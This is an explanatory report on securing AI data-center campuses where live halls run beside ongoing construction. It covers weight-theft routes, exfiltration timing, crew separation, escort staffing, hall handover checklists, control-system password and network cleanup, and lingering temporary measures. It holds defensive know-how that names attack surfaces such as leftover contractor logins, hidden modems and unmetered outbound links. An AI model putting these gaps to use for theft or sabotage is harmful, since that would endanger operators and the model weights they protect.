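An intruder who gets from the construction zone into a live hall should find the racks locked and covered by cameras. If the intruder opens a rack and takes a storage drive, encryption makes its files unreadable without the key, which a careful operator keeps elsewhere. Stealing the chips doesn't give the intruder any data either, because their memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

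A model's weights are most exposed while it is running, because the chips have to calculate with them in readable form. RAND's 2024 study therefore recommended confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to keep data in use hidden even from the machine's administrators. Without it, someone with the right login or control of the server may be able to read the weights. An attacker who has breached the hall's physical security would usually also have to compromise an account or a piece of software to do this.

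The thief must then get the file out. IAPS points out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and it is hard to send them out unnoticed. The time a transfer takes is simply

time = file size ÷ outbound speed

One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, would take a little over two hours to send out at a billion bits per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection. If the operator limits outbound traffic from the machines that hold weights to a million bits per second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives defenders much more time to notice it.

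A limit of this kind offers little protection against someone on a building site who can connect a device and walk out with it, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a coin. The operator also needs to block unused ports and search people and tools on the way out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built centers with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and strict partitions between systems. RAND considers the technology proven and says such centers can be built today. The centers are meant for running finished models in national security and emergency response, so the proposal doesn't directly solve the problem for a large training campus.

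During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, which makes dividing up the network and inspecting the traffic less useful, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation also singles out the management systems, which include a small computer in each server that lets staff control it remotely. A compromise there can spread across the whole cluster. Contractors may have helped set up these systems, which is one reason leftover accounts and passwords matter.

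Physical entry is therefore only one step toward stealing the weights, but a valuable one. Thiergart and colleagues call physical security the foundation for all their other protections. Most of the defenses above are irrelevant against a saboteur, who can break a pump without a decryption key.

### The incident record, and what its gaps mean

Abilene has the fullest public record of incidents at a campus that was both live and under construction, and it is about injuries. Chow found that people had called 911 from the first campus 14 times since December 2024. The article's examples are all medical, including a crushed foot and possible heat stroke. On October 1, 2025, the day after Crusoe announced the campus was live, a worker was found dead in a portable toilet. Police suspected a medical event and saw no signs of foul play.

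One electrician told Chow that the standard of work expected at Abilene was lower than at other sites. If that were true of the electrical systems, it would matter for reliability. Oracle rejects the article's main claims. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, Souders (2026) writes for Oracle that the company's partners have carried out more than 14,000 safety inspections and that the incident rate is about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark. Oracle declined to give Chow the data behind that rate. Neither side discusses theft, trespass or sabotage, so their accounts don't show whether any occurred.

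There seem to be no well-documented public cases of fires, cut cables or sabotage in a construction zone affecting a live AI hall. The clearest deliberate attacks on data centers in this period were drone strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, which caused temporary outages and were unrelated to building work.

No public case links a theft of model weights to building work. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice a theft and often don't have to report one. IAPS notes that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. Bloomberg Government says state breach laws and securities rules can require disclosure, but the state laws mostly concern personal data. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires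 large AI developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

The lack of public reports proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance that someone had stolen weights through a construction site. If the public would hear of 90% of such thefts, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 1%. If the public would hear of only 20%, your estimate should fall only to about 8%.

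The record is also short. Up to early December 2026, Abilene, the two Colossus sites and New Carlisle had together spent about five years both live and under construction. When no events have been observed, a statistical rule of thumb says with 95% confidence that the true rate is below three divided by the time observed, which here is about 0.6 thefts per campus per year. So even if every theft became public at once, five years without a reported theft could not rule out a rate of one theft per campus every two years.

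## How are construction crews kept out of live halls?

Most construction workers never need to enter a live hall. Operators usually put a solid barrier between the construction zone and the live halls, give crews a separate site entrance, and escort the few workers who have to cross. Owners of large AI campuses publish little about their arrangements, so the most detailed guidance comes from other sites where crews build near sensitive operations, such as government intelligence facilities, airports and nuclear plants.

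*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a report for the Security Industry Association (SIA), recommends four controls for partly live sites: zoned access, temporary surveillance, clear lines between "live" and "construction" areas, and playbooks for responding quickly to incidents. SIA is a trade body whose members sell security equipment and services, so it gains if owners buy more of both. Still, marking a boundary clearly costs little, and bodies with nothing to sell recommend much the same. The bigger problem is that the report covers all four controls in one sentence and doesn't explain how to carry them out.

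### From the site gate to the hall door

Separating construction crews from staff starts at the site entrance. Secure Community Network (2024), which advises Jewish institutions in North America on security, recommends that construction workers have their own entrance and park away from staff and visitors. On an AI campus, this separation would also make it easier to notice a construction worker near the live buildings.

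Deliveries can still mix the two groups. *Planning and Operational Security Guidance for Construction Projects at Airports* (Polsgrove, Gabrielson et al., 2021) suggests two gates for a storage yard, an outer one to the road and an inner one to the airfield. The inner gate can stay locked while an outside driver unloads. The same layout would let a truck deliver pipe to a campus without entering the live zone.

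The barrier itself should have no gaps. Polsgrove and colleagues recommend a continuous, visible fence, mainly to stop honest workers from wandering into the wrong area. Indoors, they recommend temporary walls that reach the ceiling so that nobody can climb or throw something over them. They also advise checking for drains wide enough for a person to fit through, and inspecting outdoor sites after storms, when erosion may have opened a gap under the fence.

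According to Dunton, the construction contract usually covers fences and gates, while a separate security contract covers door readers, cameras and alarms. Unless one person is in charge of both, a gap where the fence meets the building can go unfixed for a long time because each contractor thinks the other is responsible for it.

Badges limit where a worker may go. WCAA (2025), the authority that runs Detroit's main airport, confines contractors to the construction site, and anyone who needs access through a particular security door or gate must request it in writing. A campus could also set each badge to expire when the worker's job is due to end. Airports often have trouble getting badges back at the end of projects, and some charge the contractor a deposit and refund it only when every badge is returned.

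Guards also need to know whom to admit. Some airports give them a "go list" of people allowed through a gate rather than a "stop list" of people to turn away. If a stop list is out of date, someone the contractor fired yesterday can walk in, whereas an outdated go list makes a new worker wait at the gate.

Temporary cameras cover the areas that permanent ones don't reach yet. If the contractor installs its own, Secure Community Network advises agreeing in advance that the owner's security director will hear about any incident they pick up. Some airports also put guards in temporary towers to check that crews stay within the limits of an open site.

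Shared utility rooms are the hardest places to keep construction crews out of. If one data hall in an Abilene building is live and electricians are still fitting out another, the electricians and the live hall's staff both have a reason to enter the utility hall they share. Secure Community Network recommends planning for access to utilities, air conditioning and fire controls. One sensible rule would be to treat a utility room as part of the live zone from the day a live hall first depends on it. Construction workers would then enter only for a specific task and with an escort, and locked cages would cover the panels that feed the live hall. But walls can't separate a crew from a system it has come to connect or replace, and much of the cooling work at Colossus 1 was probably of this kind.

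### The rules for SCIFs

The most developed written rules are for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), rooms or buildings the US government has approved for handling intelligence secrets. The US Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets the basic requirements, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details.

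Under the 2021 specifications, every SCIF renovation must have barriers that separate workers from operations, keep them from entering without permission and block their view. Under the 2010 standard, a worker who has to enter an operating SCIF needs either a security clearance or an escort cleared to that SCIF's level. Workers who stay on the construction side may not need specially cleared escorts once a barrier protects the SCIF.

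A SCIF's permanent boundary includes its floor, its ceiling and every opening for a duct, pipe or cable. The boundary must be built so that any break-in leaves visible marks, even above a false ceiling or below a raised floor. This standard would be hard to meet in a data hall, which needs many openings for power, water and networking.

Each project also needs a construction security plan, which sets out who may enter the site, how guards check them and how inspectors review the work. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by designers at the engineering firm AECOM, lists 17 headings for such a plan. They include "adjacencies" (what lies next to the secure space), control of drawings, storage of materials, construction workers and site security.

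The plan must exist before the government awards the construction contract. This is probably one of the most useful rules for an AI campus to copy, because bidders can then price in the walls, guards and slower access. A contractor who learns of them later will ask for more money or more time. The plan would also need updating if the project grows, as Abilene did.

A site security manager writes the plan, and an accrediting official approves it. The same official later decides whether the SCIF may open. The manager is responsible for all security on the project, inspects the site throughout and reports any violation to the official within three business days. On a small project, someone already on site can do this job as an extra duty. According to NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction arm, the command that asked for the building appoints the manager.

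The appointment matters because it gives the job to someone who answers to the building's user rather than its builder. At Abilene, a manager appointed by OpenAI or Oracle could only complain unless the lease and the construction contracts included a right to inspect the site and stop work.

Some of the SCIF rules would need changing for a live campus. Three business days is too long to wait for a breach report when a model is running next door, since the official might not hear until Wednesday about a breach on Friday. Private companies also can't grant government clearances and would have to rely on their own background checks. And the rules rest on the assumption that the public interest in secrecy justifies long delays, which a company paying for idle chips may not accept.

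The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also suggests identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches of people entering and leaving. On an AI campus, exit searches might catch a drive containing stolen model weights.

### How many escorts would a campus need?

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a campus has 6,000 construction workers on one shift. Each day, 2% of them need to enter live buildings, and one escort can watch five workers. The number of escorts is

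6,000 × 2% ÷ 5 = 24 per shift

Each row below changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Workers entering | Escorts per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 120 | 24 |
| One escort for two workers | 120 | 60 |
| Crews of three, each in a different room | 120 | 40 |
| Each visit lasts a quarter of the shift, evenly spread | 120 (30 at a time) | 6 |
| 10% need to enter | 600 | 120 |

The figure of six is optimistic, because visits tend to bunch up and crews can't always wait for a free escort. The row for crews of three is more realistic than it may look, since an escort can watch five people in one room, but not when two are behind a row of racks and a third has gone down the corridor for a tool.

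The last row shows how much a barrier can save. Suppose that without a wall, 10% of the workers would have to enter live areas, most of them only to reach their own work site. If a wall and a new entrance reduced this to 2%, the site would need 96 fewer escorts per shift. At $50 an hour per escort and ten hours per shift, that would save $48,000 a day, or about $1.4 million a month, so a temporary wall would probably pay for itself quickly.

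Finding qualified escorts is a bigger constraint than paying for them. Even 120 escorts would cost only about $1.8 million a month at that rate, less than 3% of the $65 million a month that an idle Abilene building loses. But all 120 would need to be trustworthy and know enough about electrical or cooling work to tell a repair from sabotage. A guard without that knowledge can make sure a worker stays in the right room but may not notice that the worker has opened the wrong valve.

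A barrier also leaves fewer chances for a mistake. If 120 workers entered on each of 300 working days, there would be 36,000 entries a year. If escorts lost track of one worker in every thousand entries, there would be 36 lapses a year, or 180 with 600 workers a day.

Escorts are therefore best for occasional visits. Polsgrove and colleagues advise airports to check whether escorting is feasible before relying on it, and some airports limit how many times each year the same person may enter under escort. The limit stops contractors from using escorts to avoid the background checks required for a badge. A technician who enters a live hall every day should pass those checks and have a badge for that hall.

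### When the boundary moves

A campus that opens in stages has to move the boundary between its live and construction zones each time a stage opens. According to Epoch AI's dates, Abilene had to do this three times in the year after its first building opened. The eight buildings contain 32 halls, so the boundary may have moved far more often if the halls opened one at a time.

When a third building opens, crews must move the construction fence to its far side, and the road in front of it must close to construction traffic. Hundreds of badges must stop opening its doors. The operator's guards take over from the contractor's, with new instructions and a new list of names. If the badge change comes a day late, an electrician who means no harm can walk into a live building by the same route as the day before.

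Polsgrove and colleagues report that security problems often occur between phases of a project. They recommend stopping construction until crews have moved all the barriers and entry points into place. Their evidence comes from focus groups, interviews and case studies, and they don't count incidents, so it is unclear how frequent these problems are. But the claim is convincing, because several groups have to change their habits on the same day when the phase changes.

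Stopping all 6,000 workers would be expensive, and probably unnecessary if most of them are far from the boundary. The crews near it could stop while the rest carry on. If crews finish the new barrier before they take down the old one, the building sits between two closed barriers for a while, and there is never an open path from the construction site into a live hall.

Much of the airport guidance on changing conditions is about avoiding confusion. Airports should keep a current list of the entrances in use, put up signs before an entrance closes, and brief contractors in detail whenever the rules change. Signs may need to be in several languages. People who return after a long absence need a refresher, since the fence may have moved.

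A site can also temporarily shrink its secured zone. Some airports have done this so that construction workers in the removed area don't need an airport badge. A data center could do the same with a cooling yard that needs rebuilding. This would be safe only if a physical barrier moved at the same time and the live hall no longer depended on anything in the yard. Otherwise, workers would face less paperwork but could still do as much damage.

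### What carries over from airports and reactors

Like AI campuses, airports have large outside workforces, layouts that change often and operations that can't stop. But their security rules are mainly meant to keep weapons and unvetted people away from passengers and aircraft, so they don't cover secrets that could be carried out on a drive.

Polsgrove and colleagues identify construction by tenants as a weak point at airports, because the airport usually isn't leading the planning. They also warn that the people who move a tenant's equipment into a new building may not know the site's security rules. The same could be true of the tenants' rack installers at Abilene and Shackelford, and a security plan that covers only the developer's crews would miss them.

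Nuclear plants offer a stricter model, though mostly for preventing accidents. Under US regulation 10 CFR 52.79(a)(31), a company applying for a combined license to build and operate a reactor at a site with several units must assess how construction could harm the safety equipment of the reactors already running. It must also describe the controls that will keep those reactors within their "limiting conditions for operation", the minimum equipment and performance they need to run safely.

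The Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia is the best-known example. Southern Nuclear's *Vogtle Plant Brochure* states that Unit 1 began commercial operation in 1987 and Unit 2 in 1989. The company applied to build Units 3 and 4 on the same site in 2008, according to the NRC's *Introduction and Interfaces*, part of the US nuclear regulator's review of the project. Some of the controls were mundane, such as requiring the builders to account for the running reactors' flood analysis when managing the slope of the construction site.

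An AI campus could use the same method without a regulator. Its engineers would list the construction tasks, work out which live systems each task could affect, and decide when work must stop. For example, if a live hall has two power feeds and one is out for repair, nobody should dig near the other. This would help most with what seem the most likely accidents on a mixed site, such as cut cables and mistaken connections.

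The rule is less useful against theft and sabotage, which a license application covers in a separate security plan. The NRC withholds Vogtle's plan from the public, so outsiders can learn how the plant protected its running reactors from construction accidents but not how its guards kept thousands of builders away from them.

Vogtle also had to move its boundary. Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, says the builders turned over Unit 3's fuel-handling area to the operations staff so that the site could receive nuclear fuel, with specific security measures for it. Other parts of the project were still under construction. An AI company could similarly keep model weights out of a hall until the hall's security works, even if its computers are ready earlier.

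The biggest difference is that a reactor can't start without the regulator's permission, whereas Abilene's owners could largely decide for themselves when each boundary was good enough.

### Fire exits and emergency access

These barriers could trap people in a fire or delay an ambulance. A temporary wall may block a corridor the designers planned as an escape route, and a new fence may stop a fire engine at a locked gate. The risk is real on a site as large as Abilene, where workers have already had medical emergencies.

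Even SCIFs have to meet the ordinary fire and life-safety codes. One solution in the 2021 specifications is an emergency exit that can't be opened from outside. A temporary wall could have such doors too, but if workers' only way out of an unfinished hall is through a live one, a fire alarm will send them into the live hall. Someone could set off the alarm for that purpose. Ideally, each zone has its own exits to the open air. Where the building doesn't allow this, guards can watch the connecting door during an alarm and search the live hall before normal work resumes.

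Dunton recommends agreeing with the emergency services in advance on how they will enter, making sure their radios work with the site's, and practicing together. The site's design should also leave room for fire engines and escape routes. On a campus that opens in stages, these arrangements need to be checked again whenever the boundary moves, because a new fence may block a route that firefighters have practiced.

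## What must be checked before a new hall joins the live zone?

Before a new hall joins the live zone, its operator needs to know that the builders installed what it ordered, and that none of them can still get in through a door or over a network. US military building specifications and official guidance on operational technology (OT) cover most of the checks, though none of these documents is specific to AI campuses. A sensible order for the handover is:

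| Step | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop all work in the hall, or list what remains | Unfinished jobs that give crews a reason to return |
| 2. Inspect the room and the hidden cable runs | Missing, wrong or added parts |
| 3. Change the locks | Keys that nobody can account for |
| 4. Cancel construction badges | Badges of people who have finished their work |
| 5. Remove temporary networks and contractors' remote access | Ways in that bypass the guards |
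| 6. Replace default and shared passwords | Logins that installers or strangers know |
| 7. Record serial numbers and firmware | Software with known flaws, and later swaps of equipment |
| 8. Test doors, cameras and alarms in front of a witness | Devices that are in place but don't work |
| 9. Connect the hall to the campus network | Unexpected traffic between new and live halls |
| 10. Admit model weights | Missing approvals for any earlier step |

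The operator should change the locks and badges right after the inspection, because inspecting a hall does little good if a crew can return that night. The operator must also change the passwords before connecting the hall to the campus network. Otherwise, someone might use an installer's old login to get into the live halls' systems too.

### Closing the hall to its builders

Few buildings are completely finished at handover, so contractors keep a "punch list" of defects and remaining jobs. *Electronic Security System Acceptance Testing* (2023), a US Army Corps of Engineers specification for military projects, requires the contractor to review this list every day while testing doors, cameras and alarms. If the contractor doesn't resolve the items to the government's satisfaction, the whole test fails.

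A data hall could open with some painting left to do, but every remaining job will bring a worker into the live zone. Crews should at least finish anything that involves opening a wall, floor or electrical panel first.

Inspectors then compare the hall with drawings that show what the crews actually built, and with a list of installed equipment sorted by location. USACE requires the contractor to supply both. Cables above ceilings and under floors are easiest to check before crews cover them, so inspectors have to start checking them well before handover. If a cable doesn't appear on the drawings, someone has to trace it to both ends to find out whether it is only a leftover.

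Dunton reports that operators have found missing or wrongly installed parts of their security systems only after the warranties expired, with little chance of recovering the cost. A specification can run to more than 70 pages and list exact part numbers, yet owners often can't see what subcontractors order. Dunton gives no figure for how often faults are found this late, but the report is plausible because security devices can fail without symptoms. A missing alarm sensor has no noticeable effect until someone forces the door, whereas a broken pump soon overheats a hall.

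Glenn Lemke of the security firm Pavion told a panel at the 2026 ISC West security trade show that a technician who makes one installation mistake may repeat it 60 to 70 times, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026). This is a practitioner's account rather than a measurement, and the article doesn't tie it to a particular site.

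Repeated errors are easy to find with spot checks. Suppose a hall has 600 sensors, card readers and cameras, and crews wired 60 of them wrongly. An inspector who opens 30 devices at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if someone has tampered with a single device, the same sample has only a 5% chance of including it. Spot checks are therefore good enough for checking workmanship, but devices that guard the most sensitive doors need individual inspection.

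Changing the locks is simple if the builders fitted temporary lock cylinders during construction. Swapping the cylinders at handover makes every construction key useless at once. The change should include equipment cabinets, electrical panels and roof hatches as well as doors.

Cancelling badges requires no new hardware, but someone has to remember to do it. Lemke listed badges left in the system after people finish their work as one of the risks of running a site. Locksmith Ledger's *Growing Opportunities in Data Center Security* (2026), an account of the same panel by the same journalist, specifies that these badges remain active. If a site has had 8,000 workers and 1% of them left without having their badges cancelled, 80 old badges would still open doors.

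It is safer to cancel every construction badge for the hall on a fixed date and reissue the few that people still need. Guards should then try some canceled badges at the doors, because a door controller may keep its own copy of the access list and miss the update.

### Cleaning up the building controls

Contractors have to connect to the power and cooling controls before the building's permanent network exists. They might put a wireless access point in a mechanical room and connect their laptops to it. Under USACE's *Cybersecurity for Facility-Related Control Systems* (2024), contractors on military projects may set up temporary networks but may not extend them beyond the site, link them to unrelated networks or allow access from outside. Each company that sets one up must sign a statement that it complies. An AI company that wrote the same rules into its contracts would have a list of temporary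 networks to remove at handover.

The specification covers control systems whose failure would do low or moderate harm, and USACE tells designers to add requirements for systems whose failure would do more. The cooling controls in a hall that trains a leading model may well need those added requirements.

Undeclared connections are harder to remove. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, warns that contractors' remote-connection equipment often has no clear owner and may be missing from equipment lists. For example, a chiller supplier could easily leave a cellular modem in a cabinet to monitor its chillers.

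*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends looking for equipment through both a physical inspection and a network survey. Both are needed because a network survey won't detect a modem that is switched off, and a walk through the hall won't reveal a remote-access program on a server.

The passwords on a new hall's devices need to be changed twice. Manufacturers ship many devices with default passwords that anyone can look up, and the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends changing all of them. The installer usually does this during setup, so the installer's staff know the new passwords. The owner therefore needs to change them again before the system goes into operation, a step that ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), an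 overview of the main international standards for industrial control systems, assigns to the owner.

A handbook on the same standards from VDE Verlag, a German technical publisher, explains that developers often set up temporary accounts with simple passwords to avoid typing a complex one at every login. These accounts are often still active after commissioning.

IEC 62443-2-4 (IEC, 2023) lists what firms that install or maintain control systems should be able to do for an owner, including deleting accounts that are no longer needed and producing a log report to prove it. Because the standard describes what a firm should be able to do, the owner still needs to ask for the deletion and the report in the contract.

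Rushing this step is dangerous because an operator that loses a password could be locked out of its own cooling system. NIST warns that many OT systems have no way to recover a lost password, and that some allow only one shared password for each level of access. It advises keeping copies of passwords in a secure place that staff can reach in an emergency.

Once the contractors' logins no longer work, the operator can make a lasting record of the equipment. It should include the version of each device's firmware, its built-in software, to show whether known security flaws affect the device. CISA ranks user accounts as a high priority, firmware as medium and serial numbers as low. That ranking suits an ordinary plant, where serial numbers are mainly used to get support from the manufacturer. On a campus with builders next door, serial numbers should rank higher because they can reveal that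 someone has swapped a device since handover. They can't reveal a change inside the original device, so engineers also need to compare its firmware with a trusted copy from the manufacturer.

SecuritySpecifiers' *Guide Specification*, a template for commercial projects, has the contractor give the owner a secured spreadsheet of every security device, with its location, network settings, user name and password. Anyone who copied that file could log in to the whole security system, so the owner should change the passwords after receiving it.

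### Testing doors, cameras and alarms

Installers usually run their own acceptance tests, a manager at an electrical firm told Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine. But a technician who misunderstood the wiring plan will probably repeat the mistake when testing. USACE addresses this by having a government representative watch every acceptance test. The contractor must first run the complete test alone and certify that the system is ready, so the witness doesn't have to watch obvious failures.

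Where a site has motion or fence sensors, the contractor also provides a "test intruder" who tries to set them off by walking, running, crawling, jumping or climbing. By default, this person must be 70 to 72 inches tall and weigh 175 to 190 pounds, so that the results are realistic and repeatable. The witness can ask for unaltered records of alarms, door openings and video. Checking these records can reveal a camera that shows a clear live picture but saves nothing.

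After the contractor has fixed all the defects, the system must run for days while an operator investigates the cause of every alarm. USACE suggests more than nine days for a large system that combines alarms, door control and video. False alarms are a particular concern beside a building site because dust, vibration and passing trucks may set off sensors, and guards who hear twenty false alarms a night will soon stop checking them.

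Security tests can also find dangers to the people inside. An example procedure from WBDG, a library of US building guidance, checks that people can still get out through a door with a magnetic lock.

With USACE's default of 15 days' notice before the tests begin, even a system that passes every test needs more than three weeks from notice to acceptance. If a test fails, the contractor must write a report and then wait at least five business days for a review meeting. Dunton, by contrast, describes installers of data center security systems who have days rather than weeks to get them running.

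Some of the work can start earlier. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) describes "cybersecurity commissioning" that begins during planning and runs alongside construction, so that the control systems have security approval by the time people move in.

### Connecting a new hall to live ones

CISA, following IEC 62443, describes dividing a control network into zones, groups of equipment that need the same protection. Links between zones, called conduits, carry only authorized traffic. If each hall is its own zone, malware from a contractor's laptop in the new hall cannot spread as easily to the live ones. NIST recommends blocking all traffic between zones except what the operator has specifically allowed, and cautions that such barriers don't stop malware from spreading within a zone.

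An operator that doesn't know which traffic the controls need can record the traffic inside the new hall during commissioning, write the rules from that record, and put them in force before opening the link to the live zone. NIST suggests temporarily allowing all communication between two parts of a network and recording it, which may also reveal connections nobody knew about, but that would be a poor idea if one part already runs a live hall.

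The integrated systems test at the end of commissioning conflicts with this separation. At Abilene, four halls share one utility hall, so simulating a power failure for the fourth hall might disturb three already running models. The new hall's controls may also have to exchange signals with the live halls' controls before the new hall has passed its security checks.

One solution is to test the whole building before the first hall opens, with load banks in place of the missing racks. Later tests can then deliberately fail only the equipment that serves the new hall. This is safer for the live halls, but it may miss a fault that appears only when all four halls run real work together.

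The operator could instead save its training progress and pause the live halls. An idle Abilene building costs roughly $90,000 an hour, so a six-hour pause would cost about $540,000, which may be reasonable for finding a fault under controlled conditions. A temporary link for the test should carry only the signals the test needs, and engineers should remove it the same day.

Failed tests also disrupt the order of the handover. If the cooling controls need retuning, the contractor has to log in again, and the operator must then change the passwords again and check the settings. It makes sense to leave the final password change until the hall has passed its integrated test.

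### When contractors have to come back

Suppliers need access after handover too, because equipment breaks and warranties oblige them to fix it. If a technician repeated an error 60 times, fixing it might take 60 escorted repairs in a live hall. Locking suppliers out completely could also give them an excuse to refuse warranty work.

After acceptance, USACE lets contractors work on a control system only with equipment that the government provides or has individually approved. An AI campus could keep a few clean laptops for contractors to use, so that a supplier's own laptop doesn't bring in malware from the supplier's last customer. The supplier's software would have to run on those laptops, so the operator should settle this with the supplier before signing the contract.

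Remote repairs are quicker but riskier, because an escort can't watch the technician in person. NIST calls multi-factor login (such as a password plus a code from a phone) an accepted best practice for remote access to OT. The operator can also keep the supplier's account disabled, enable it only for an agreed repair and record the session. Suppliers responding to a fault at night will object to waiting for access, so someone with the authority to open the connection has to be on call.

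How much access vendors need depends partly on what the owner buys. A joint government guide on the website of the FBI's internet crime center, IC3, advises choosing products that owners can maintain and change themselves, with minimal dependence on the vendor. Whether the owner or the vendor does the repair, CISA recommends updating the equipment record every time a device enters or leaves the system, even in an emergency.

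### Which work should a new hall run first?

A new hall doesn't have to go straight from empty to holding a company's best model. Under staged admission, it starts with work that would do little harm if someone stole it, and receives valuable weights only after passing all its checks. A reasonable sequence, based on the checks above rather than on any operator's published rules, would be:

1. Burn-in tests, in which the new computers run dummy calculations at full load to expose early failures.
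2. Models whose weights anyone can already download, running on test data.
3. The company's own models, starting with the least valuable.

Burn-in can run during the nine-day security test, which removes much of the cost of waiting. If an idle Abilene building loses $65 million a month, one of its four halls loses about $5 million in nine days, but some of that time would go to burn-in anyway.

The second stage tests storage, networking and monitoring under realistic conditions. It should not involve customers, because their private conversations could leak even if the model is public.

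Encryption can enforce the final stage. If the system that holds the decryption keys rejects requests from unapproved halls, weights copied there by mistake remain unreadable. Whoever would suffer most from a theft should approve the hall. ISAGCA has the "asset owner" approve the handover of a control system, but notes that several organizations can share one role. At Abilene, Crusoe could reasonably approve the cooling controls, while OpenAI should make the final decision about its weights.

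Staged admission has limits. Malicious code left by a builder can stay inactive until a valuable model arrives, so a trial period without incidents doesn't prove that a hall is clean. A new hall is also hard to keep isolated for long on a campus like Abilene, where all eight buildings are due to share one network.

Dunton discusses halls that open beside construction but not which work they should run first. Crusoe mentioned early training and inference at Abilene in its September 2025 announcement but didn't explain how that work was chosen. It may have been less sensitive, or just the first job that was ready.

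## Why do temporary security measures stay in place?

Temporary security measures tend to stay because keeping them is easier than replacing them, and often nobody is assigned to do it. A temporary measure is anything that fills in until the permanent control works, such as a guard post, a fence, a camera on a trailer or an exception to the badge rules. In the SIA report, Dunton lists perimeter systems that aren't working when a data center goes live as one of the industry's predictable failures, which leaves owners relying on temporary measures "until corrected". Dunton doesn't say how many sites have this problem or how long the corrections take.

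Suppliers of temporary equipment see it more favorably. David Fortune, in *Where Construction Meets Security*, describes a live campus with more than 1,000 contractors, several buildings at different stages and a layout that changes every week. Fortune calls temporary security "the bridge" that protects such a site until the permanent systems come online. Fortune heads the data center practice at PLUGOUT, a supplier, and so has a commercial interest in this view. But the argument is sound within limits, since it makes no sense to set a camera pole in concrete beside a fence that will move in six weeks.

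The two accounts are compatible, because Dunton describes permanent systems that are late, while Fortune describes a site where it is too early for some of them. In both cases the temporary measure should end when the permanent system works, but neither writer explains who makes sure the temporary measure ends.

Temporary measures can also stay in place for a long time even when construction is on schedule. Based on Epoch AI's dates, a guard post needed until the last building opens would stand for 13 months at Abilene and 33 months at New Carlisle. By then, many of the people who set it up will have left.

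Nobody seems to have published figures on how often temporary measures at AI campuses outlast their purpose. An operator could calculate them from a list of its open exceptions and their start dates, but it has good reason not to publish that list, because it would show attackers where the gaps are.

### How a stopgap becomes permanent

Suppose the alarm on a stretch of fence isn't ready when a building opens, so the operator posts a guard there. For several reasons, the guard will probably still be there two years later.

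One reason is the way companies budget. The construction budget pays for the permanent alarm, and the operating budget pays for the guard who covers for it until it works. Once the construction budget closes, someone has to request new money to finish the alarm, while the guard's wages continue automatically. At $50 an hour, staffing one post around the clock costs $438,000 a year. Finishing the alarm may well be cheaper, but neither sum is large compared with the cost of an idle building, and the manager who would have to request the money isn't necessarily the one who would save it.

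Temporary measures can also stay in place because it is unclear who is responsible for replacing them. Separate contracts for fences and alarms lead to what Dunton calls the "everyone and no one" problem. Crusoe, its contractors, Oracle and OpenAI could each reasonably assume that another was dealing with the missing alarm at Abilene.

The lack of incidents also makes the guard seem effective, but it is weak evidence. If someone tries to break in once every ten years on average, about nine years in ten will pass without an attempt, even with no guard.

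Finally, the operator needs the guard again for the next phase. When crews start on the neighboring building, the fence may have to move, so the operator sensibly puts off installing the alarm until the fence line is final. After several phases, everyone is used to the guard, and the contractor who was supposed to install the alarm may have gone to another job.

Guards are expensive, which gives operators some reason to remove temporary guard posts. Dunton reports that a main reason operators adopt new security technology is to rely less on on-site guards. A guard post is therefore probably easier to remove than a measure that costs nothing to keep, such as a shared badge or an exception that exists only on paper.

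### What is worth keeping

Some temporary measures are worth keeping permanently. If the builder puts up a strong fence early on the final fence line, removing it would be wasteful. A trailer camera may cover a blind spot that the designers missed. Software can make such cameras more useful. Dunton relays user reports that it cuts nuisance alarms by as much as 90% after a short learning period, although the view on a building site changes so often that the software may need to keep relearning.

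A temporary camera that is kept in place still has to go through the same handover checks as the permanent equipment, and someone must make sure it no longer sends video to the contractor. Dunton warns that small differences in software versions routinely break the links between security systems, so a camera that nobody updates may eventually stop working with the other systems.

Other measures do more harm the longer they stay. Suppose ten technicians share one badge for a utility room. The entry log shows only that one of the ten went in. When one of them leaves the company, the operator can't cancel that person's access without locking out the other nine, so the operator is tempted to leave the badge active. Similarly, letting crews prop a door open during deliveries may be reasonable for a month while a guard watches it, but the habit can easily continue after the guard has moved elsewhere.

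A guard standing in for an alarm can judge whether a person looks out of place, which a sensor can't, but gets tired and can't watch the whole fence at once. It often makes sense to keep the guard alongside the alarm, but if the guard stays instead of the alarm, someone should have decided this and be able to explain why.

The operator can test a temporary measure by asking whether it would choose the same one if it were starting again today. If so, it should write the measure into the permanent security plan and pay for its upkeep.

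### Secure rooms approved under old rules

The best-documented exception without an end date applies to SCIFs, the US government's rooms for intelligence secrets. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 705, set uniform security requirements for them. It let agencies keep running existing SCIFs under the rules that applied when each was last accredited, or formally approved. An older SCIF has to meet the newer rules only when it comes up for re-accreditation. The directive gives no date for that and leaves the details to a separate standard.

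The Intelligence Community standard that followed in 2010 also let older SCIFs keep their existing alarms until re-accreditation, but unfinished projects had to meet the new rules or request a waiver. An AI campus could make the same distinction when it raises its standards partway through construction, because changing an unfinished building is usually much cheaper than changing one in operation.

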